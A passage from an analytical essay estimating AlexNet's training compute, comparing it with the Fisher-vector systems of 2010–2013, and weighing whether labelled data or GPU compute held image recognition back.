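| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 75 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4 |
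| Total | | | 724 |

*Rows are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.*

At two FLOP per multiply-add, a forward pass takes 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP, and the operation-counting formula gives

1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ = 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives the same total, and Erdil and Besiroglu use it as the baseline for their model of progress since 2012.

The hardware method gives nearly the same answer. A GTX 580 has 512 cores that run at 1.544 GHz and perform two operations per cycle, for a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Two cards running for five and a half days at 33% utilisation perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The operation count implies that the cards ran at 31% of their peak, which is a good rate for two cards that had to exchange data. AlexNet's figure is therefore much more reliable than those for the pipelines.

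### On the same test as the Fisher vectors

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 contest data, the only year for which the organisers had released the test labels. Their results on this data are directly comparable with those of the older systems, which used the same training images, categories and test images.

AlexNet reached 83.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 74.3% for Sánchez and Perronnin's Fisher vector system and 71.8% for the 2010 winner, NEC-UIUC. It made about a third fewer top-5 errors than the Fisher vector system and 40% fewer than NEC-UIUC.

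A small part of this lead came from extra computation at test time. The program ran the network on ten crops of each test image (the four corners, the centre, and their mirror images) and averaged the results. With a single crop, top-5 accuracy was 81.7%.

### Four results from the 2012 contest

The team entered the 2012 contest under the name SuperVision, and its winning result appears in the literature as both 83.6% and 84.7%. Neither score came from the network described above, and the figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP does not apply to either.

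| System | Top-5 accuracy, 2012 | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.8% (validation images) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Five networks, averaged | 83.6% | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| One network, pretrained on all of ImageNet | 83.4% (validation images) | 0.7–6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Those five plus two pretrained networks | 84.7% | 0.4–1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best hand-engineered entry (University of Tokyo) | 73.8% | unknown |

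*The ranges assume 10 to 90 passes of pretraining.*

The entry that used only the contest's images averaged the predictions of five similar networks, so it took five times the compute of training one. Russakovsky and colleagues list its 83.6% as the official result. The 84.7% entry added two networks that the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories. One pass through those images takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so eight passes take more compute than training the original network. Krizhevsky and colleagues do not give the number of passes, so the compute estimates for these two networks span a wide range.

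Pairing AlexNet's best-known accuracy, 84.7%, with its best-known compute figure understates the compute required by a factor of roughly 8 to 30. That compute figure comes from *AI and compute*, which deliberately excludes ensembles (groups of networks whose answers are averaged), so it corresponds to the 81.8% accuracy of a single network.

Adding networks improved accuracy much less than the change of method did. Four more networks raised it by 1.8 percentage points, and the two pretrained ones by another 1.1. The single network was already eight points more accurate than the Tokyo team's entry, which also averaged several classifiers, each trained on different Fisher vectors.

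The hand-engineered entries had stopped improving. XRCE won in 2011 with 74.2% and scored 72.9% in 2012, behind the Tokyo team. The new dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder, so the drop is weak evidence that the method had reached its limit. But AlexNet's lead was not due to weak competition, since the field included the previous year's winner.

### The old and new systems side by side

The table compares all three systems on the 2010 test. The FLOP figures for the two pipelines are the earlier estimates from run times and operation counts.

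| | NEC-UIUC (2010) | Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) | AlexNet, one network (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 71.8% | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 52.9% | 54.3% | 62.5% |
| Training FLOP | 0.9–2.9 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Outer limits | 0.3–5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4–2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7–5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Machines | 20 servers for features, 12 for classifiers | 1 server | 1 computer with 2 graphics cards |
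| Days | about 3–9, then up to 7 | 7 | 5–6 |
| Rough hardware price | $60,000–120,000 | $3,000–6,000 | $2,000–2,500 |

The price row has the weakest support in the table. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists a launch price of $499 in November 2010, and TechSpot's *GeForce GTX 580 in Detail* reports a retail price of $529. Both prices are for the 1.5-gigabyte version, and the 3-gigabyte version that the Toronto team used presumably cost more. The table includes about $1,000 for the rest of the computer. Neither pipeline team published a price, so the table uses an assumed price of $3,000 to $6,000 per server with two Xeon processors, and counts 20 servers for NEC-UIUC.

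### Dearer in FLOP, cheaper in dollars

AlexNet used about 43 times as much training compute, in FLOP, as the 2011 Fisher vector system, and was 8.7 percentage points more accurate. The ratio could be as low as 24 or as high as 120, but the difference in compute is too large to be an artefact of the estimates.

AlexNet appears to have used only somewhat more compute than the 2010 winner. The ratio is between 1.6 and 5, with outer limits of slightly below 1 and about 16. The pipeline estimates are so rough that the two may have used the same amount. A comparison with the 2010 winner, which published the most detail of the earlier winners, could therefore show an 11-point rise in accuracy for almost no extra compute, while a comparison with the 2011 system would show a fortyfold increase in compute.

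The 2011 system is the better baseline because Sánchez and Perronnin beat NEC-UIUC with about a tenth of the compute. NEC-UIUC's 2010 system was therefore well below the scaling curve for hand-engineered methods and used much more compute than 72% accuracy required. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, but the similarity to the fortyfold gap here is a coincidence.

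These ratios compare systems that reached different accuracies, so they are not compute-equivalent gains. A smaller convolutional network or a shorter training run might have matched the Fisher vectors' 74.3% with much less than 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Krizhevsky and colleagues had no reason to look for one, because they wanted the highest accuracy their GPUs allowed.

AlexNet does better on the other rows of the table. It took about as many days as the Fisher vector system, on hardware that was cheaper unless XRCE's server cost less than about $2,500. This was possible because its two graphics cards had a combined peak of 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 20 times that of the XRCE server and more than that of NEC-UIUC's 20 machines together (2.6 × 10¹²). On the XRCE server, at 17% utilisation, the same training run would have taken about 200 days. So a team with a 2011 server and no graphics card could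 not realistically have trained AlexNet, even though most laboratories could have afforded the Toronto team's equipment.

AlexNet can also take less computation to label a new image. With a single crop it needs 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP, while the Fisher vector system needs about 7 × 10⁹, before counting the descriptors. About 5 × 10⁹ of that goes to comparing the patches with the clusters in both channels, and another 2 × 10⁹ to scoring 1,000 categories. With ten crops, AlexNet needs about twice as much as the Fisher vector system. AlexNet took more computation to train because it had to process each image repeatedly. XRCE's program described each training image once and then fitted classifiers to the stored result. AlexNet's description of an image changed whenever the weights changed, so the program had to recompute it on each of the 90 passes. Each pass took three times the computation of a forward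 pass, so training was equivalent to labelling every training image 270 times.

### A thousand machines and a weaker result

A group at Google used a large amount of computation on a neural network before AlexNet but did not achieve AlexNet's result first, which suggests that computation alone was not enough. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the network, which had a billion weights and ran on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days.

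The group mainly wanted to test whether a network could learn to detect things like faces without labels. It trained the network to compress each of 10 million frames from YouTube videos into a code and reconstruct the frame from that code. One unit learned to respond to faces and distinguished them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The group then added classifiers on top and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet pictures.

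Google's billion-weight network reached 19.2% top-1 accuracy on roughly 10,000 ImageNet categories, compared with 16.7% for the Fisher vectors of Sánchez and Perronnin. Without the YouTube stage, it scored 16.1%, slightly below the Fisher vectors. Later in 2012, a version of AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer reached 32.6% on the same categories, using about a tenth as many weights. The teams split the images differently, but both found that the split made little difference. By then, a hand-engineered method from Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues had also overtaken the Google network, with 21.9%.

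It is less certain that the Google group used more FLOP than AlexNet. If its cores were like those of NEC-UIUC and ran at 17% utilisation, three days of work would come to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over 20 times AlexNet's total. But some cores were reading data and sending messages, so utilisation was probably lower. An operation count gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each pass through the YouTube frames, but Le and colleagues do not report how many passes they made. If they made fewer than eight, the YouTube stage took fewer FLOP than AlexNet's training.

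The result is still good evidence that hardware alone was not enough. Several differences between the two networks affected how well they used it. Le and colleagues deliberately gave every position in the image its own weights, so what the network learned about an ear in one corner did not help it recognise an ear in another. Their network also spent most of the three days reconstructing video frames, a task only loosely related to naming objects. Its ordinary processors were spread over 1,000 machines and had to send each other a lot of data, while AlexNet's two cards could read each other's memory directly.

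### How many years of progress AlexNet was worth

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* expresses AlexNet's jump in accuracy as years of progress at the earlier rate. The contest's best top-5 error fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4%, but AlexNet's official error was 16.4%. The extra 7 points equal about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

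That calculation treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain. AI Impacts thought this unlikely, since cutting error from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Using the logarithm of the error, which counts equal percentage reductions as equal progress, AlexNet represented four years of progress. Using one divided by the error, it represented six. All three results fall short of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts was looking for.

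AI Impacts warned that the contest had been running for only two years, which leaves the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Two years of results give only one year-to-year change, which could fit many different trends. The organisers had also changed about a third of the categories between those two years.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Using the single network's 18.2% error instead of the five-network score lowers the three answers to about two, three and four years. If the earlier trend is instead measured from the 2010 winner to the best hand-engineered entry of 2012, which had an error of 26.2%, progress before AlexNet was only one percentage point a year, and the answers rise to about 10, 13 and 17 years. The calculation also leaves out compute, so it cannot separate the effect of a better method from that of a training run 40 times larger.

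## Whether labelled data or compute held image recognition back

AlexNet was trained with more compute than earlier neural networks, but it also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. No comparable collection existed before ImageNet. If earlier networks failed mainly for lack of labels, forecasters can learn little about compute from the timing of the 2012 shift.

Researchers disagreed about whether labelled data or compute was the more important constraint. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, emphasised data, which she said "will redefine how we think about models" (History of Data Science, *ImageNet*). Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a Swiss group, emphasised hardware, writing in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing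 and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, credited both data and hardware, along with better ways to stop networks memorising their training images, such as dropout.

In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". But in the epilogue, they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Both statements can be true if enough compute was available before enough labelled data was, so it matters when each became available.

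### How ImageNet was built

Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. For each category, a program queried several image search engines, adding synonyms and translations to find more pictures. Most of the results were wrong, so people had to check every picture. Among mammals, an average of 26% of the pictures showed the right animal, with a high of 80% for bottlenose dolphins and a low of 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

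Li's 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimate that checking 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories, three times per picture and at two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. In summer 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers read a definition and clicked on the pictures that matched it. Some skipped the definition and made errors with words like "keyboard", which can also mean a rack for keys, so the team added a quiz.

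ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million by that December and 11 million by April 2010. According to the project's 2017 slides, 49,000 workers from 167 countries worked on it between 2007 and 2010.

Li's slides do not give the cost of labelling ImageNet, but lecture slides from Georgia Tech list a typical price on the site of one cent for a yes-or-no answer about one picture. ImageNet's workers checked more than 160 million candidates, so three answers on each would have cost about $4.8 million at that price. The real bill was probably much lower, because workers judged many pictures in one task. The contest's training images are about a twelfth of the finished collection, so their share would be at most about $400,000. Even at a tenth of that, or $40,000, the labels would have cost over ten times as much as the computer that trained AlexNet. But Li's team paid for them only once, and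 other laboratories could use them for free.

Earlier collections were far smaller.

| Collection | Labelled images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Postal digits used by LeCun and colleagues in 1989 | 7,291 | 10 |
| Caltech-101 | 9,144 | 101 |
| Caltech-256 | 30,607 | 256 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 × 32 pixels) | 50,000 | 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 10 |
| ImageNet contest, from 2010 | 1.2 million | 1,000 |

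*The Caltech rows count all images, and the others count training images only.*

LabelMe, another collection of the time, had hundreds of thousands of images, but in 2009 only 85 types of object in it had more than 500 images each. Li counted 6,570 such types in ImageNet.

### What graphics cards could do by 2011

Until 2007, programmers who wanted a graphics card to do calculations unrelated to graphics had to rewrite them as drawing operations. A few groups trained small neural networks this way in 2005 and 2006, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

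The 2010 result from Cireşan and colleagues is the clearest evidence that compute had been holding networks back, because neither the labels nor the training algorithm was new. They trained plain, fully connected networks on MNIST, which was over a decade old. Their best network misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor and saved about six months of processor time. They report more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per network. At six FLOP per update, each network took at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, over half of what the 2011 Fisher vector system needed for 1,000 categories of photographs.

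Before each pass, however, the team's program rotated, stretched and bent every digit, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice. The team was using compute as a substitute for more labelled images. This works well for digits, since a bent 7 is still a 7 and people's handwriting differs in much the same ways. It works less well for photographs, since distorting a picture of a dog's face can't produce one of its back.

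The group then moved to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported training them 10 to 60 times faster on graphics cards than on a processor. The cards included the GTX 580, which was later used to train AlexNet. That August, the group won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), an overview by group member Jürgen Schmidhuber, human test subjects made twice as many errors and the best non-neural method made six times as many. The networks had trained on only about 27,000 images.

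The same group got quite different results on CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs. Shifting the training pictures slightly cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3% and made each pass only a fifth longer. Tripling the number of filters per layer from 100 to 300 then made each pass take almost five times as long but lowered the error only to 19.5%, where it stayed with 400 filters. With 50,000 photographs, the group was short of varied training images, and more compute barely lowered the error. The group concluded that convolutional networks were the best image recognisers "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

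### Two years with both

| Date | Labels | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | | Nvidia releases CUDA |
| December 2008 | ImageNet reaches 3 million images | |
| 2009 | ImageNet goes online | |
| Early 2010 | | MNIST record on a GTX 280 |
| 2010 | First contest, with 1.2 million training images | |
| November 2010 | | GTX 580 goes on sale |
| January 2011 | | Convolutional networks on the GTX 580 |
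| August 2011 | | Traffic sign contest win |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | on two GTX 580s |

The labelled data and the graphics cards arrived at almost the same time. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on the older GTX 285. Two GTX 285s might therefore have trained AlexNet in two or three weeks, if the network had fit in their smaller memory. This supports the epilogue's account that the hardware was nearly ready and ImageNet was the missing part.

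Almost two years passed between the launch of the GTX 580 and AlexNet's win, and the contest images were available throughout, so a shortage of labels or hardware can't explain the delay. One likely reason is that few people tried. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers at the time believed a recognition system had to be designed by hand. A leading conference had also rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks.

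Software was another obstacle. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories, which is close to the ImageNet contest in number of images. Its error was 6.5%, against 10.0% for the best earlier method. Each pass took 3.4 hours. Judging by its layer sizes, the network needed about 75 million multiply-adds per image, a tenth of AlexNet's number. If the team used a GTX 580, their program ran at about 2% of the card's peak, while Krizhevsky's reached about 31%. At 2%, AlexNet's training would have taken around 11 weeks on two cards. (Probably somewhat less, since the program was more efficient with large networks.)

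Network design also affected accuracy. A year after AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus used smaller, more closely spaced filters in the first layers and restored the connections that AlexNet had cut to fit on two graphics cards. A single network's top-5 error fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. The new network trained on the same labels for 12 days on one GTX 580, about as many card-days as AlexNet.

### More compute on small and large collections

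Sánchez and Perronnin varied both the amount of training data and the computation per image. They increased the number of clusters in their Fisher vectors from 16 to 256, which made the vectors 16 times longer and required about 16 times as much computation. This added 0.7 points of top-5 accuracy with 10 ImageNet categories and 13.5 points with 1,000.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. With 10 categories, five random guesses include the right one half the time, and even the short vectors scored 97.5%, so longer vectors could add at most 2.5 percentage points. The longer vectors removed 28% of the errors with 10 categories and only 20% with 1,000.

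Their experiment with photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, is more convincing because it kept the same 18 categories and varied only the number of images. The scores are mean average precision.

| | Short vectors | Long vectors | Gain from longer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 images | 35.1% | 39.9% | 4.8 |
| 926,000 images | 44.5% | 55.7% | 11.2 |
| Gain from more images | 9.4 | 15.8 | |

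Longer vectors alone added 4.8 points and more images alone added 9.4. Together they added 20.6, which is 6.4 more than the sum of the separate gains. Most of the extra images came in the increase from 45,000 to 926,000, which added 0.6 points for short vectors and 5.3 for long ones. So in hand-engineered systems, labelled data and computation already improved accuracy more when both increased.

### The same network with and without ImageNet

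Zeiler and Fergus tested how much training on ImageNet's labelled images improved a convolutional network's accuracy on Caltech-101, using 30 Caltech training images per category. Trained from scratch on those images, their network reached 46.5% accuracy. It reached 86.5% when they trained it on ImageNet first, then kept those layers fixed and trained only a new final classifier on the Caltech images. Two leading rival methods scored 81.4% and 84.3%.

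Without training on ImageNet, a network much like AlexNet lost to the older methods by more than 30 points, even though the hardware was good enough to train the winner of the 2012 contest. On Caltech-256, the network pretrained on ImageNet beat the best rival method using six training images per category, while the rival used 60. Zeiler and Fergus had removed the few Caltech images that also appeared in ImageNet, so the overlap does not explain the result.

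This experiment is the best single piece of evidence for the importance of labels, but pretraining also added a great deal of compute, with 70 passes through 1.3 million images. The experiment does not show how much the same compute would have achieved on the Caltech images alone, but it would probably have been very little. On another small collection, NORB, the networks of Cireşan and colleagues classified every training image correctly after three to six passes, which left little for further passes to correct.

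ImageNet's labels were also less useful for other kinds of pictures. On the PASCAL 2012 benchmark, whose photographs often show several objects, the pretrained network scored 79.0%, below the best rival's 82.2%.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989. The original images are lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits. The network has 9,760 weights and needs about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, so training it with 23 passes through 7,291 digits takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training AlexNet took roughly 7 million times as much compute. The 1989 run lasted three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop.

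| Version | Training images | Passes | Relative compute | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 23 | 1 | 4.1% |
| Modern methods | 7,291 | 80 | 3.5 | 1.6% |
| 1989 methods, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 30 | 2.7% |
| Modern methods, more images | 50,000 | not given | not given | 1.25% |

The modern methods included a better measure of error to train on, small shifts of the images, and dropout. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the result as an improvement made without additional compute, but 80 training passes take 3.5 times as much compute as 23. The version with more images used about 30 times the original compute.

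Karpathy also tried more passes over the original images with the original methods, and the error barely changed. Extra compute helped only when combined with more images or with methods that made better use of the existing ones. Improving the methods reduced the error more than using seven times as many images did, which is evidence against the idea that early networks lacked only labelled data. However, digits are easy to recognise, and the improved methods included shifting images and dropout, which are themselves ways to cope with a small dataset.

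### Returns to 300 million images

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tested whether labels were still scarce five years after AlexNet. Image collections had stayed about the same size while networks had grown larger and graphics cards more powerful. The team used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images that software had labelled from web signals. About 20% of the labels were wrong.

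A 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on JFT-300M and then trained further on ImageNet reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% when trained on ImageNet alone. The 1.7-point gain took a dataset about 250 times larger and eight times as many training steps.

Compute limited this result. A full schedule was about ten passes through the images, but the team ran out of time after four, which took two months on 50 graphics cards. On COCO, a benchmark for locating objects, the score was still rising, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images, with an increase of about 3 points for 152 layers and 1.9 for 50. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review of this and similar work on Instagram photographs, found that network size appeared to be the bottleneck in every case.

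Sun and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that scores on other tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images. The team made four passes through each subset, so 30 times as many images also meant 30 times as much compute. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more data and more compute, though people often cite it as a law about data.

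Other features of a collection also matter besides the number of images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compared JFT-300M with a version ten times larger, using vision transformers, which need more data than convolutional networks. The larger version gave better accuracy even before training had used every image in the smaller one. No image had been repeated by then, so the advantage must have come from something other than the number of images, perhaps more varied pictures or better labels.

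### Why the question has no single answer

Training compute is proportional to the number of images multiplied by the number of passes, so the size of a collection largely determines how much compute a network can use. Training AlexNet for ninety passes through a collection the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Toronto team's cards could have done that in under six hours and the Xerox server of 2011 in about eight days, so a laboratory with only that many labelled photographs had little need for graphics cards. The Xerox server would have taken 200 days to make the same number of passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Even the Toronto team's two cards would have taken over two months with the full release of 15 million.

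ImageNet therefore relieved the shortage of labelled images but created a shortage of compute. AlexNet's accuracy cannot be divided into a share from labels and a share from compute, because the effect of each depended on the amount of the other.

In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to later ImageNet results, compute limited AlexNet's accuracy more than data did. The formula predicts top-1 accuracy by multiplying a compute term by a data term. For AlexNet's compute, its 1.2 million images and the methods of 2012, these terms are 0.71 and 0.86, which gives 61%. Unlimited images would raise the prediction to 71%, and unlimited compute would raise it to 86%.

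These figures suggest that compute was the tighter limit by 2012, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that later advances in method mostly saved compute rather than data. But the formula can't show what held networks back before ImageNet, because it is based on systems that generally had at least the contest's images to train on. It predicts that AlexNet's accuracy would fall by about two points with only 50 images per category, which the Caltech experiments make very hard to believe. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

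### Whether compute set the date

Neither compute nor labelled data alone set the date of the transition. Without ImageNet, networks on graphics cards would still have won contests in digits, traffic signs and Chinese characters, as they did in 2010 and 2011, but they would probably have kept losing to hand-engineered systems on ordinary photographs. The Fisher vector teams had the same 1.2 million labelled images as the networks, and their accuracy stayed near 74%.

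Cheaper compute did determine when a university laboratory could first afford a training run like AlexNet's, which was around 2009 or 2010. Labels became available at about the same time, but for unrelated reasons. Amazon had announced Mechanical Turk in November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*, so a team could have started on a similar collection two or three years before Li's did. The labels would then have been ready before the hardware was affordable, and there would be a much stronger case that compute set the date of the shift to deep learning. If nobody had built ImageNet, a lack of labels would have held image recognition back even after the hardware became affordable. Even a perfect forecast of chip prices in 2006 would not have been enough to predict the date, because it also depended on whether anyone would pay for millions of labels.

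## How much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet

The Fisher vector team at XRCE had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs as the Toronto team but used about a fortieth of the compute. It might have reached AlexNet's 83.0% accuracy by running a larger version of its own system. The compute-equivalent gain of the 2012 shift at that accuracy is the compute this larger run would have needed, divided by AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. XRCE published no such run, so any estimate relies on argument and extrapolation.

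### The argument that AlexNet was a large saving

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They thought this figure might strongly understate progress in image recognition because it starts with AlexNet, the first system to reach that accuracy. They believed that scaling up an earlier system to match AlexNet would have taken much more compute than AlexNet did. If so, the 44-fold figure leaves out a large earlier reduction.

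They illustrate this with the board game Go. DQN was a 2013 neural network that learned to play video games, and AlphaGo was a later program built for Go. They think scaling up DQN until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. As an extreme case, they note that brute-force search, which tries every possibility, solves many problems in principle, so the total compute saved since brute force is astronomical. They take this as some support for the idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100-fold or more.

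They did not estimate the gain for AlexNet because doing so was "less tractable" than counting the compute of networks they could train themselves. When a ratio becomes extremely large, they recommend studying the whole scaling curve instead.

The brute-force argument is limited evidence about 2012. It shows that all the progress since brute force adds up to an enormous saving in compute, but not how much of that saving came from AlexNet and how much from decades of earlier work, including SIFT and the convolutional networks of 1989. A new record also doesn't have to come from a more efficient method. In Hernandez and Brown's training runs, VGG-11, a 2014 network, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way.

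The answer also depends on what counts as scaling up. Hernandez and Brown allow more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to prevent overfitting (memorising the training images), and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Under this definition, a 2011 team could also have used the millions of ImageNet photographs outside the contest. The estimates below assume only the contest's 1.2 million images, because the published results are based on those.

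### Extrapolating from four Fisher vector results

Sánchez and Perronnin reported four results on the 2010 test as they enlarged their system. The compute column uses the same operation count as before, which includes comparing patches with clusters and training the classifiers but excludes computing the descriptors.

| Top-5 accuracy | Change from the previous row | Patches per image | Training passes | Estimated FLOP |
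|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.2% | (SIFT, 256 clusters, one region) | 1,000 | 50 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 56.1% | Eight regions | 1,000 | 50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 67.9% | 1,024 clusters, four regions, more patches and passes | 10,000 | 200 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 74.3% | Colour channel added | 10,000 per channel | 200 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The simplest extrapolation fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The line rises 12.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 83.0% at 4.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is six times the compute of the largest of the four runs, or about six weeks on the same server, and a tenth of what AlexNet used. The line must flatten at some point, because it would reach 100% at about twice AlexNet's compute. If it stayed straight up to 83.0%, AlexNet would be the less efficient method.

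In the power law with a plateau, error = E + A / C^α, the error levels off at E as compute C grows. The table shows the best fit for several assumed values of E. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the four results.

| Curve | Typical miss (points) | FLOP needed for 83.0% | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.5 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1 |
| Power law, no plateau below 100% | 2.3 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 |
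| Plateau at 90% | 2.2 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| Plateau at 85% | 2.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 24 |
| Plateau at 80% | 2.1 | out of reach | no finite value |
| Plateau at 75% | 2.0 | out of reach | no finite value |

*Fits to the four results above.*

All six curves fit about equally well, but the resulting estimates range from a tenth of AlexNet's compute to no amount being enough. The curves with lower plateaus fit slightly better, but with only four results, that difference is very weak evidence. A gain of around 100, which Hernandez and Brown suggest for new capabilities, would require a plateau near 84%, barely above AlexNet's accuracy. The gain would be small if the plateau were a few points higher, and would have no finite value if it were a few points lower.

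More data points of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the four runs differ in several ways at once. Using eight regions added 9.9 points for about twice the compute. The next step added 11.8 points for 22 times the compute, or 2.6 points per doubling, and colour then added 6.4 points for exactly twice the compute. The first and last steps gave the classifiers a new kind of information (rough layout, then colour), and a team can add each of these only once. The middle step mostly added more patches and clusters, which is closer to what scaling up would have meant after 2011. At 2.6 points per doubling, the remaining 8.7 points would have taken ten times the compute of the final system, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, if that rate had held.

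### Changing one setting at a time

The rate would probably have fallen. Sánchez and colleagues varied only the spacing of the patches on PASCAL VOC 2007. Quadrupling the number of patches per image from 250 to 1,000 raised the score from 52.9% to 58.1%, but quadrupling it from 2,300 to 9,200 raised the score only from 60.3% to 61.8%. At 9,200, the patches overlapped so heavily that each additional one contained little new information.

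Lengthening the vectors also brought diminishing gains on the 2010 ImageNet test. With SIFT and colour together, compressed vectors of about 4,000 numbers gave 62.1% top-5 accuracy, and vectors of about 65,000 gave 72.0%. The 2011 system used about a million numbers and reached 74.3%. Each step made the vectors 16 times longer, but the first added 9.9 points and the second only 2.3. If accuracy followed a levelling curve through these three results, it would plateau at 75%, far below AlexNet's.

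The next published system, from a group at Oxford in 2013, exceeded that plateau. It reached 76.4% with an ordinary Fisher vector pipeline whose SIFT vectors had 82,000 numbers instead of 524,000. The group appended each patch's position to its descriptor, so the vector recorded layout without a separate copy for each region. The three-point curve had also mixed two systems. The two shorter vectors came from 2013, when Sánchez and colleagues carefully tuned the balance between positive and negative training examples, and the longest came from 2011. Similar tuning had raised accuracy on 10,000 categories from 16.7% to 19.1% with much the same features. It would probably have helped the million-number vectors too, so the levelling is partly an artefact of comparing a well-tuned small system with a less well-tuned large one.

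### Stacking Fisher vectors

The Oxford group's 76.4% was the baseline for a more ambitious system. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) tested whether the older features would improve if arranged in layers, as in a neural network.

An ordinary Fisher vector summarises the patches of the whole image at once. The deep version first computes Fisher vectors for thousands of small overlapping windows. These are too long to store, so the program replaces each with 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. Each training label describes a whole photograph rather than a window, so the group trained linear classifiers for the scoring on the average of all the window vectors in each image. Because averaging and scoring are linear, the same classifiers work on a single window. The program then joins the scores of neighbouring windows,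 reduces them to 256 numbers, and uses the results as descriptors for a second Fisher vector over the whole image. The final classifiers use the output of both layers.

People still designed SIFT, the colour descriptor and the form of the encoding. The clusters came from unlabelled descriptors, and only the scoring step and the final classifiers learned from labels. The group trained one layer after another, so errors in the final answer never altered an earlier layer. A reviewer for the NIPS conference, which published the paper, called the method "predominantly hand-designed".

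| System | What learned from labels | Top-5 accuracy (2010 test) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 2011 | Final classifiers | 74.3% | about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
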